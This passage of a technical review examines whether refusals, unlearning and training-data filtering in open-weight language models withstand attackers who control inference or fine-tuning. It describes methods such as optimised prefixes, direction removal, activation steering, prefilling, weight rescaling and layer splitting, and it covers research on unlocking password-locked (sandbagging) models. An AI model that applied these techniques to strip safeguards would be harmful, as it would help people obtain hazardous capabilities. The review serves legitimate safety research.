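The text attack needed changes for a similar reason. Ordinary GCG adds text after the question, by which point RMU has already distorted the activations. Łucki and colleagues instead put the text before the question and optimised it to make the unlearned model's activations match the original's. They warn that RMU's noise can make ordinary GCG fail, making the defence look stronger than it is, much as obfuscated gradients did with defences for image classifiers.

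Because an attacker may not have the original model for comparison, Łucki and colleagues also computed directions from the unlearned model alone, by contrasting hazardous questions with ordinary text or general knowledge questions. This recovered less from RMU (52.5% to 54.6%), but up to 49.4% from NPO and 56.1% from refusal training.

NPO looks the most resistant in the table, but it also reduced general performance more. The NPO model's MMLU score was 52.1%, six points below the original's, and removing directions lowered the score to 45.6%. General damage to the model may therefore have hidden some of the missing hazardous knowledge.

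Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning results support this. Training on 1,000 examples from the retain set, which did not overlap with the hazardous material, fully restored the hazardous knowledge in all three models. The NPO model must still have had knowledge that the inference-time attacks did not recover, so those attacks give a lower bound on what remains in a model. Fine-tuning on unrelated material can reveal more, though it isn't an inference-time attack.

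### Eight methods compared

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B. Five were gradient difference, RMU, circuit breakers, RepNoise and TAR, the last three of which they trained on biology texts. ELM trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject. PB&J edits the model with projections chosen to worsen its answers on the forget set. The eighth method combines RMU with latent adversarial training.

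They ran five text attacks and six "tampering" attacks on each model. Two of the tampering attacks work at inference time, one by changing embeddings and the other activations at layer 5. The other four alter the weights by fine-tuning or pruning (deleting some of them). The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology questions before and after the most successful attack of each type, along with two measures of general ability.

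| Method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | MMLU | Conversation score (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 60% | 7.1 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 59% | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% | 7.6 |
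| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |

Fine-tuning was especially effective, so the tampering column mostly shows how easily fine-tuning reverses unlearning. But because the column reports the best result of the six attacks, it also gives an upper bound for the two inference-time tampering attacks. Against TAR, for example, they reached at most 36%.

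TAR held up best, but the model could barely hold a conversation, and Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable for that reason. Circuit breakers kept the model useful, and text attacks recovered only two points. Che and colleagues ran the same general attacks on every model, and their best text attack got only 34% from RMU. Łucki and colleagues redesigned their attacks for the defence and got 54% from RMU with text alone. The circuit breaker result therefore doesn't contradict theirs, or suggest that circuit breakers would survive a similarly tailored attack. Che and colleagues also capped the size of the changes to embeddings and activations.

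### Newer tests

Removing or adding a direction has continued to work. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds its directions in the weights, without examples of the hidden knowledge. Steering an RMU model along them recovered 76.92% of its biology performance and 38.61% of its cybersecurity performance, with little loss of general knowledge. These percentages apparently refer only to the performance lost through unlearning. Steering worked less well on the Harry Potter model than on the others, even though rewording questions is enough to get around that model's unlearning. The same approach, combined with a short addition to the prompt, raised the attack success rate on a circuit-broken model from 9.6% to 82.08%.

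*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes methods that aim to make unlearning more robust by training the model to stay unlearned under the most damaging small change to its weights. It notes that this helps against both jailbreaks and retraining. But a small change to the weights is a different threat from an unlimited change to the activations. In March 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* listed activation attacks among those that nobody had yet studied adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training.

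In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of leftover knowledge without attacking the model. They compared activations for questions about a subject before and after removing identifying details from the questions. In all ten models tested, the differences pointed in similar directions for Harry Potter but were scattered for TOFU's invented authors, whom the models had never encountered.

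Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models and measured the scatter again. Attackers who put helpful context in the prompt tended to recover less knowledge from models with more scattered differences, with a rank correlation of about −0.5. That leaves about three quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained, and for some attacks the relationship was reversed. The measure may help developers compare methods, but they can't use it to certify that knowledge is gone.

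### Recovered, guessed or supplied?

A correct answer under attack may be a guess, so it doesn't prove that the model had kept the knowledge. WMDP questions have four options, and ten independent random guesses include the right answer with probability $1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 0.94$. It therefore makes no sense to count a WMDP question as correct if any of many attempts succeeds. Łucki et al. and Che et al. avoid this problem by taking one answer per question under a fixed attack.

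A recovered answer may also have come from the attacker rather than the model. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this risk with vectors optimised for exact answers. Łucki and colleagues limited the risk by optimising a single text on six questions, and Che and colleagues used 64 held-out questions for their attacks. Neither attack could contain the answers to the other questions, of which there were more than a thousand. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) instead tests models with prefills of 15 or 20 tokens taken from the correct answers, so the attacker supplies part of the answer that the test is meant to recover.

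Attacks that add a direction to the model's activations need a control too, because any large enough change might alter the answers. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering vectors recovered unlearned facts while a control recovered much less, which suggests that the vectors captured something specific to unlearning. The researchers chose the steering strength that caused the most leakage. This is appropriate for a worst-case estimate, but the control's strength needs to be chosen the same way, or the comparison will favour the attack.

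The most informative control is a model that never had the knowledge, attacked in the same way with the same number of attempts. Producing this control takes little compute with TOFU, but for real hazardous knowledge it requires training a separate model without the dangerous material.

### From the right letter to a usable answer

In Łucki and colleagues' tests of the RMU model, some optimised texts restored the model's ability to converse about WMDP questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The texts that recovered the most multiple-choice accuracy did not always make the model coherent, so an attacker using them might get a model that picks the right letter but writes incoherent text.

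Removing directions is more worrying because RMU alters only a few early layers and leaves the later layers with their original weights. If the attack gives those later layers nearly the same activations as before unlearning, the model should regain both its multiple-choice accuracy and its ability to write. The unchanged MMLU score fits this explanation, but MMLU is also multiple-choice, so it doesn't test writing.

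Che and colleagues compared WMDP with a separate set of biology tests from AISI. Models' scores on the two correlated at 0.64, but knowing how well an attack worked on WMDP did little to improve predictions of a model's performance on AISI's tests over using its ordinary WMDP score alone. The recovery of open-ended answers is better documented for Harry Potter and invented authors than for hazardous biology. Even for those topics, Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether their attacks also made the model invent more false answers, which someone without the answer key would have to sort from the true ones.

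## Does leaving dangerous material out of training avoid the problem?

Unlearning often fails because the model has already learned the material and further training rarely removes all of it. Developers can instead filter the material out of the training data. This has worked fairly well for specific facts about biology, but less well for hacking, which draws on general programming ability. Filtering also can't stop an attacker who supplies the missing information.

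### Why no attack can find what isn't there

An inference-time attack combines the model's weights $\theta$ with whatever the attacker contributes, $A$, such as a prefill, optimised vectors or edits to the activations. The answer $Y$ is computed from these two things and some random numbers. For any hazardous fact $K$, a basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

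$$I(K; Y) \le I(K; \theta, A)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If neither the weights nor the attacker's contribution reveals anything about $K$, the answer can't either, however large a change the attacker makes. Refusal training has no such guarantee, because it leaves the knowledge in $\theta$.

The guarantee is hard to obtain in practice, because deleting every document that states a fact doesn't bring the right-hand side to zero if other documents imply that fact.

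### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the main public test of filtering for open-weight models. Researchers from AISI, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they filtered out material related to biological weapons.

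Their filter first flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. The strong filter deletes all flagged documents, 8.42% of those in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak filter does the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier checks the flagged documents and clears about half of them. Even when the classifier checked documents in both phases, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

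O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the WMDP biology questions, but found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they gave the model each answer separately and counted the one it assigned the highest probability as its choice. The table gives accuracy in percent.

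| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

When the filtered models couldn't compare the options, they scored at or barely above chance (25%). Their higher multiple-choice scores may reflect leftover knowledge or shortcuts. Filtering hardly changed general ability. However, the unfiltered model didn't know much hazardous biology either, so the experiment shows that filtering can prevent a small model from learning a little, which is easier than keeping a very capable model ignorant.

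### Results under attack

These models had no chat training and therefore no refusals to get around, so the attacks tested only what information the models contained. O'Brien and colleagues used two text attacks, 16 example questions and answers placed before each question and a version of GCG. They also ran an activation attack, in which they optimised changes to the activations at five layers on 32 questions, then applied those changes to the remaining questions. They set no limit on the size of the changes.

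O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breakers trained on the same subject. Filtering held up better against GCG on average, but circuit breakers did better against the example questions. The activation attack was surprisingly effective against the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack improved the models' guessing among the options. This is plausible, because changes fitted to 32 questions could easily make a model favor longer answers, for example.

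Filtering did best against fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology papers, over ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. Still, the longest attacks took only about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training data, since the WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to prepare.

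Researchers also trained a filtered model on false information about hazardous biology, hoping to make it even less useful to an attacker. This often raised its test scores, perhaps because the false documents still made it more familiar with the subject.

### When the attacker supplies the information

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, then gave the models each question with the summary that answered it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

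Adding circuit breakers made the filtered models much worse at answering from the summaries. The combination also resisted the example questions and the activation attack better than filtering alone. But none of the models withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the summaries attached.

When an attacker supplies the dangerous information in the prompt, the combined defence depends on the circuit breakers, and embedding-space attacks have beaten circuit breakers on chat models. An attacker might therefore succeed without fine-tuning, by pasting in a paper and optimising a few vectors. O'Brien and colleagues didn't report testing these two methods together.

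O'Brien and colleagues expect a model with a search tool to add little, because people can use the tool without a model. But a capable model could still explain a document, combine it with others or work out why an experiment failed. The paper's questions don't measure that kind of help, because anyone could answer them from the summary.

### Does removing information guarantee anything?

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, studied attackers who fine-tune a released model. They measured resistance as the number of training updates the attacker needs to bring the model's loss on a harmful task below a set level. Their main result is that mutual information at release can't by itself guarantee that this number is large.

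The result covers two kinds of information. One is what the weights reveal about a particular harmful dataset, which is zero if developers filter out the whole dataset. The other is what the model's internal representation reveals about the correct answers, which is zero after perfect unlearning. Rosati and colleagues constructed a model where both are zero and the attacker needs only one update. Its input $X$ is 1 or −1, the correct answer is also $X$, and its output is $aX$. At release $a = 0$, so the output is always zero and reveals nothing. The attacker's loss is

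$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

with a gradient of −1 at $a = 0$. One step of size 1 gives $a = 1$, and every answer is then correct. The model had no information about the answers, but it was already in a position to learn them immediately.

They also showed that two models with identical outputs can differ in how fast they learn. An attention layer computes how much one token attends to another by multiplying a "query" vector by a "key" vector. Multiplying the query weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by $\alpha$ leaves this product unchanged. But under plain gradient descent, the query weights then change $\alpha^2$ times more slowly, relative to their size, and the key weights $\alpha^2$ times faster.

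Rosati and colleagues tested rescaling on two of the Deep Ignorance models, which they fine-tuned for 293 updates on WMDP biology questions. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% on 100 held-out questions and the strongly filtered model scored 45.3%. Rescaling raised the filtered model's score to 54.0%, and a different rescaling lowered the unfiltered model's to 42.7%. They conclude that filtering may do little or nothing to resist tampering once rescaling is taken into account.

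The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. An attacker would rescale a model to make it learn faster, so a fair comparison would use the fastest-learning version of each model, but Rosati and colleagues sped up only the filtered one. They also used the full set of WMDP questions, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped because models could guess the answers, so some of the improvement may come from better guessing. The experiment does show that the measured advantage of filtering depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale, which an attacker can change with almost no effort.

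None of this weakens the case for filtering training data to defend against inference-time attacks. Rescaling leaves the model's outputs and residual stream unchanged, so a prefill, an optimised input vector or an edit to the residual stream has the same effect before and after rescaling. Rosati and colleagues state that their results do not undermine limits on what attackers can extract at inference time.

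### Hacking and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried leaving cyberattack material out of the training of a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects. Moonshot therefore seems to have removed the dangerous material only from this later training, after the model had learned whatever was in K3's pretraining data. This is a weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and a poor test of what filtering the pretraining data could achieve.

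Without the removal, the new training would have raised the hacking score by 57.5 points. With it, the score still rose by 48 points, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The same difference doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. That may slow some attackers, but someone running the model themselves can retry the tasks it fails. Prefilling easily overcame the model's refusals in FAR.AI's test, so they probably won't keep attackers from using the remaining skill either.

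The remaining increase is probably large because hacking relies on skills that programmers also need, such as reading unfamiliar code, finding mistakes in it and testing a fix. A model can learn these from material that nobody would filter out. Some hacking material may also have slipped through the filter. But the increase doesn't simply track coding ability, since K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, only about five points more than K3.

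Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot's announcement is a launch post, not a technical report. Moonshot has since published the weights, so outsiders can test how well the released model hacks. To measure the effect of removing the cyberattack material from training, they would also need the version trained with it.

### Facts, habits and skills

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a small part of the training data contains it. A model is unlikely to guess which mutation had a particular effect on a virus if it has never read about the experiment. Filtering works less well for tendencies such as writing insults or agreeing to harmful requests, which don't require precise knowledge. When they tested models from the SafeLM project, whose developers had filtered out harmful text more generally, filtering didn't consistently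 improve resistance to fine-tuning.

Filtering out scientific knowledge has also had mixed results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective in one evaluation, and that removing an entire field seems to give more durable protection than removing a niche topic. This may be because a model can reconstruct a missing topic from the rest of the field.

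Reconstruction is likely to become a bigger problem as models improve, because a model that reasons well could infer a hazardous fact from several harmless ones. Language models can already infer general knowledge from scattered pieces of their training data. It is an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering, and results from the *Deep Ignorance* models can't answer it because those models are too small. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times their size.

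### What legitimate users lose

A filter broad enough to prevent reconstruction will also remove a lot of useful science. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' tests on labelled documents, their list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The list includes "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells", which are common terms in medical research. Average scores on general tests could easily hide a loss that mainly affects virologists.

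Researchers can make up for some of this by giving the model the papers they need. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed-weight model could offer a library of such papers only to users it trusts. Anyone can give an open-weight model the same papers.

Leaving out material on hacking may do more harm to a model's legitimate uses, because people who defend software need to find the same flaws as people who attack it. A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something or removed too much, and may then have to start again.

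### Is filtering safety training?

Filtering changes what a model learns in the first place, whereas safety training usually teaches a model to refuse, break down or forget. AISI lists filtering separately from fine-tuning methods that resist tampering, and considers it one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. A filtered model's success is therefore not evidence that refusals can survive an attacker who controls inference. Filtering limits the damage when refusals fail, as long as the model can't work out the missing information and the attacker doesn't already have it.

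## Does control of inference defeat every trained refusal in principle?

Most of the trained refusals described so far have failed against some inference-time attack. Either developers haven't found the right training method yet, or no method can work when the attacker runs the model. Control of inference doesn't guarantee success, because the attacker also needs a model that still has the harmful ability and a practical way to reach it. Current models usually meet both conditions, but a program can contain an answer that nobody can extract just by controlling how it runs.

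The argument against trained refusals has three premises:

1. The attacker can carry out any computation on the weights and change any intermediate state.
2. The weights retain the ability to produce the harmful answer.
3. The attacker can find a state that releases the answer, at an acceptable cost.

If all three are true, the attacker can bypass the refusal. A common shorter version of the argument is that the knowledge is in the model and the attacker controls the model, so the attacker can get the knowledge. This version leaves out how much effort the search takes, and the argument can fail if it takes too much.

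The premise about control is true of anyone who runs the model on an ordinary computer.

### Forcing the model's output

A model converts its score $z_i$ for each token into a probability with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Because $e^{z}$ is always above zero, every token has a positive probability at every step. Real software may round tiny probabilities to zero, but the attacker can still choose those tokens by hand. Any model can therefore produce any text, including any harmful answer, however it was trained.

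An attacker who chooses every token can make even a model with random weights produce a particular answer, but only if they already have that answer. If a model spreads its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens at each step, the chance of sampling one particular 500-token answer is $128{,}000^{-500}$, or roughly $10^{-2554}$.

The premise about ability therefore needs a definition of ability that excludes answers the attacker supplies. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives one for prompts. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well when asked, and possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't provide the capability itself, so it can ask a model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

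The same test makes sense for prefills, vectors and activation edits. A model that wasn't trained on the necessary material and can't derive it fails the test, so the argument doesn't apply to it. But showing that a model lacks a capability is hard, because someone may find a better prompt.

### A theorem about prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions some prompt can always undo safety training. They describe the text a model produces as a mixture:

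$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

$P_-$ behaves badly, $P_+$ behaves well, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. Safety training makes $\alpha$ small. Each sentence typical of $P_-$ then acts as evidence that the model is continuing a text of that kind, and shifts weight towards $P_-$. If the two parts differ by at least $\beta$ per sentence, measured by KL divergence, the number of sentences needed is

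$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how close the model's behaviour must come to that of the bad part.

The required prompt length grows only logarithmically as the behaviour gets rarer, so a short prompt can elicit even very rare behaviour. For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. If $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 20 and $\beta$ is 10, the bad part starts with a weight of about two in a billion. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula then gives 2.6, so three sentences are enough. If the weight were $10^{-100}$, the attacker would need 24 sentences.

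In an experiment on Llama-2-13B-Chat, the model's behaviour changed after about three misleading sentences, and a preset prompt telling it to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The misleading sentences came from a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly, which stood in for $P_-$. The experiments covered attitudes, such as agreeableness, not hazardous skills.

The theorem assumes much of what needs to be proved about refusals. It requires the model's bad component, $P_-$, to keep behaving badly after any prompt and to have a fixed positive weight $\alpha$. Softmax does not guarantee a fixed weight. Suppose training makes each additional harmful sentence ten times less likely than it would be under $P_-$. The model then gives a harmful text of $n$ sentences only $10^{-n}$ times the probability that $P_-$ gives it, so no fixed $\alpha$ works for every length. Recovery training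 would have this effect if it worked at every depth, but the versions tested so far get weaker as the prefill gets longer.

Bad behaviour also isn't the same as competence. The theorem would still hold if $P_-$ consisted of confident instructions that don't work.

### A theorem about activation edits

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, analyse what happens when someone adds vectors of length $r$ to a model's activations. They score behaviour from −1 to +1, where +1 means that the model always gives the kind of answer the edit aims for. Suppose the edit moves the last layer's activations in a direction that separates the two kinds of answer by a margin $\Delta$. Then

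$$B(r) \ge \tanh\big(\Delta\lambda r + \text{arctanh}\, B(0)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ relates $r$ to the size of the change at the last layer. Their main interest is in making models safer, but the formula works in either direction, and they also used such edits to make a safety-trained model behave worse.

If a model complies with 5% of harmful requests (a score of −0.9), an attacker needs a $\Delta\lambda r$ of about 2.9 to raise compliance to 95%. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\Delta\lambda$ at between 0.1 and 3, so the vectors' length, $r$, would need to be between about 1 and 29.

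A second theorem predicts that, for small edits of size $r$, the loss of the model's ability to answer unrelated questions grows with $r^2$, while the change in behaviour grows with $r$. Halving the edit therefore halves the change in behaviour but cuts the loss of ability to a quarter, which would explain why moderate edits can remove refusals and leave a useful model. Experiments on knowledge questions and coding followed the predicted pattern.

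The second theorem gives only an upper limit on usefulness, so it guarantees that a large enough edit does damage, but not that a small one leaves the model capable enough for the attacker. The theorem about behaviour also assumes an edit direction that already separates compliant answers from refusals. Subtracting average activations produces such a direction for ordinary chat models, but the theorem doesn't establish how hard it would be to find one in a model trained not to have it.

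### An answer that control cannot release

A program might print a secret answer when the user enters the right password. If it stores the answer in readable form and merely checks the password first, anyone who controls the program can delete the check. If it instead stores the answer encrypted, with the password as the key, and the key isn't stored anywhere, deleting the check makes the program print a meaningless string, because it needs the key to reconstruct the answer.

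For example, suppose the answer is 1011 and the key is 0110. Encryption compares them digit by digit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. The program stores only 1101. Someone with the key can compare it with 1101 in the same way and get 1011 back. Someone without the key learns nothing, because each of the 16 possible answers would give 1101 with one of the 16 possible keys.

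This program contains the answer if its cipher encrypts a long text with a short key. With a 256-bit key, only one key is likely to turn the stored string into readable text, so the string determines the answer. But unless the cipher has a weakness, the attacker has to search about $10^{77}$ keys, which would take more than $10^{51}$ years on average at a billion billion keys per second. The attacker therefore can't get the answer, even though they control every step of the program.

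Neural networks can work this way too. For two binary digits $a$ and $b$, the expression

$$\text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Layers of such units can carry out any fixed sequence of logical operations, including decryption. Some possible networks therefore hold an answer that no white-box attack can release without the key. The claim that control of inference defeats every refusal is false for programs in general, and for neural networks as well.

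This doesn't give developers a practical defence, because legitimate users would need the key. An open-weight model is supposed to help any student with harmless chemistry questions, without requiring a key, while refusing to help a weapon-maker. Whatever makes the model use its chemistry knowledge for the student must then come from the weights and the harmless question, and the attacker has both. Encryption suits knowledge meant for a few trusted people. If nobody should have the knowledge, it is simpler to leave it out of the model. Without a key, developers would have to hide how the model determines when to help, which is a problem for program obfuscation.

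### Locks made by training

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models that somewhat resemble the encrypted program. A password-locked model imitates a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one otherwise. Without the password, one 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote code like a 1-billion-parameter model. They then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning without the password.

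On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject often unlocked the ability in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password. Rewarding correct answers also worked in many cases, but not when the locked model rarely produced any.

One demonstration can't teach a model to program, and this one contained nothing about the password, so the ability must have been intact behind something like a removable check. To test whether the locks were easy to remove only because they had been added to finished models, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a toy task. Models locked from the beginning took two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small.

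These were fine-tuning attacks, and the researchers made no special effort to protect the locks against jailbreaks. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, a fixed activation edit at inference time unlocked an ordinary locked model but not one with circuit breakers. Removing the weights that the training had added also removed that protection, whereas a cipher would have been harder to break.

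Gradient training will probably produce checks instead of ciphers, because it improves a model in small steps and so works best when a partly correct solution scores better than a wrong one. With a good cipher, a key with 255 correct digits out of 256 is as useless as a random key. An attacker's optimiser can't make gradual progress against such a lock, but the developer's optimiser would struggle to learn one for the same reason. Developers could avoid the problem by setting the weights by hand, as in the network that compares binary digits, but then the lock would not come from training.

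### Expensive compared with what?

Whether an attack is worth the effort depends on the attacker's alternatives. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that nobody would spend a large fraction of a model's pretraining compute on breaking its safeguards, because an attacker could train their own unprotected model instead. The same reasoning applies to alternatives that take less effort, such as using an older open-weight model, a textbook or a helpful expert.

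Suppose breaking a refusal costs $1,000. If an older model gives the same answer for $10, the refusal protects nobody. If the only alternative is years of laboratory training, the refusal might deter many people, though not a well-funded group. The premise about cost can therefore be true for one request and false for another on the same model.

Attackers can also share the results of a search. To test this, Kuo and colleagues chose the best of their 96 abliteration edits on one set of requests and tried them on others. The table gives the percentage of requests on which at least one edit worked against Llama-3.1-8B.

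| Defence | Requests | One random edit | Best edit chosen beforehand | Best ten chosen beforehand | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM | AdvBench | 4 | 84 | 96 | 96 |
| SEAM | BeaverTails | 4 | 58 | 70 | 73 |
| SEAM | HarmBench | 5 | 8 | 93 | 93 |
| TAR | AdvBench | 13 | 30 | 52 | 68 |
| TAR | BeaverTails | 5 | 6 | 15 | 26 |
| TAR | HarmBench | 30 | 40 | 61 | 77 |

Against SEAM, a handful of edits accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. One person could find them and publish the edited models, and everyone else would only need to download them. With TAR, each user would have to do more of the work, because different requests tended to need different edits. Choosing a single edit can fail, as the 8% for SEAM on HarmBench shows, but choosing five raised that figure to 90%.

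### Could refusal and ability be inseparable?

A trained refusal could survive an attacker with full control of inference if removing it also destroyed the model's ability to answer. The attacker would then have no state to find in which the model both complied and answered competently.

Current evidence mostly points the other way. Kuo and colleagues applied a single abliteration edit to each version of Llama-3.1-8B and measured general ability before and after. The Alpaca score measures how closely answers to everyday instructions match reference answers.

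| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Alpaca before | Alpaca after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.0 | 67.0 | 31.6 | 34.5 |
| SEAM | 63.0 | 61.5 | 31.3 | 35.1 |
| TAR | 47.4 | 48.4 | 28.9 | 21.6 |

The only large loss was in TAR's Alpaca score, which fell by about a quarter, while its MMLU score rose slightly. Losses in general ability also matter less than they seem to, because an attacker can use the edited model for harmful requests and the original for everything else. A better test would measure competence at the harmful task itself, which neither benchmark does.

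In GPT-OSS 120B, refusal and ability are partly linked because the model uses the same reasoning stage to refuse requests and to solve problems. When Struppek and colleagues skipped that stage, the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell by an average of 14.8 percentage points. With their tailored prefill, which imitated the model's own safety analysis, the score fell by only 4.1 points, so an attacker can bypass refusal and keep most of the model's ability.

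A complete link between refusal and capability would be hard to create because models use the same skills for permitted requests. If a model helps with ordinary toxicology, it must have internal states in which it can use its toxicology knowledge and isn't refusing. The attacker needs to bring a harmful request close enough to one of those states without losing the request's meaning.

Kuo and colleagues saw signs of this in an abliterated Llama model with 1 billion parameters. They plotted its activations after it had written 128 tokens in reply to each of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The activations for the harmful requests it answered had moved towards those for the harmless ones. It refused every harmful request whose activations stayed apart, but also several whose activations had moved, so the shift doesn't fully explain the attack.

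Current models seem to represent harmfulness and refusal separately, which lets an attacker remove the refusal and keep the understanding. Refusal and ability might be inseparable if a model needed the same features to understand a request and to recognise it as dangerous, because erasing those features would leave it unable to answer. Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* training makes abliterated models answer harmful requests less reliably, but it ties the errors to one kind of edit.

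### A limit on slowing down fine-tuning

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves a negative result about a different defence, which tries to make fine-tuning impractically slow. Gradient descent must take smaller steps where the loss curves sharply. If the greatest curvature is $L$, a safe step size is about $1/L$, so a larger $L$ means more steps.

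The paper's method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing the model's behaviour. A weight matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches vectors in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values in a few layers by a huge factor, then inserts layers that cancel the effect. Small training steps then have no numerical effect, and larger ones wreck the model. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its biology knowledge unlearned, a factor of 10,000 made fine-tuning fail at every learning rate tested. Even a factor of a billion changed scores on general tests by no more than about one point.

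An attacker who understands the method can undo it. Let $M$ be the largest singular value in a network of $n$ layers. By splitting each layer into $k$ layers, which adds at most $(k-1)n$ of them, the attacker can reduce the largest value to

$$M^{1/k}$$

If $M$ is a million, splitting each layer into three reduces it to 100. The attacker's work grows in proportion to $k$, so the developer has to multiply $M$ by a large factor to make the attacker add one more layer. In a test with a single altered layer, two extra layers overcame a factor of a million and three overcame a factor of a billion. When the researchers altered every layer of a model with 360 million parameters, overcoming a factor of 100,000 took about four times as many parameters, and a factor of 10 million took ten times as many.

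A further theorem shows that, under standard assumptions about the network and its data, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the curvature without limit while preserving the model's behaviour. The attack therefore applies to a wide class of defences that work by slowing training.

None of this proves that refusals must fail at inference. The theorems concern an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and Rosati and colleagues state that their work does not address inference-time attacks. SpecDef leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so a prefill would succeed exactly as often as before. Rosati and colleagues recommend methods like SpecDef for preventing accidental loss of safeguards, and suggest that protection against determined attackers may have to come from cryptography or secure hardware.

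### Where researchers disagree

Four groups whose work bears on the question have different attackers in mind.

| Source | Attacker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* | Fine-tunes with enough data | Can undo any safeguard, so defences can only raise the cost |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | Fine-tunes with limited compute | Developers can make real progress |
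| Kuo and colleagues | Abliterates, prefills or fine-tunes | Robust safety requires removing harmful knowledge |
| Struppek and colleagues | Prefills | Every tested model is vulnerable, but some newer ones resist better |

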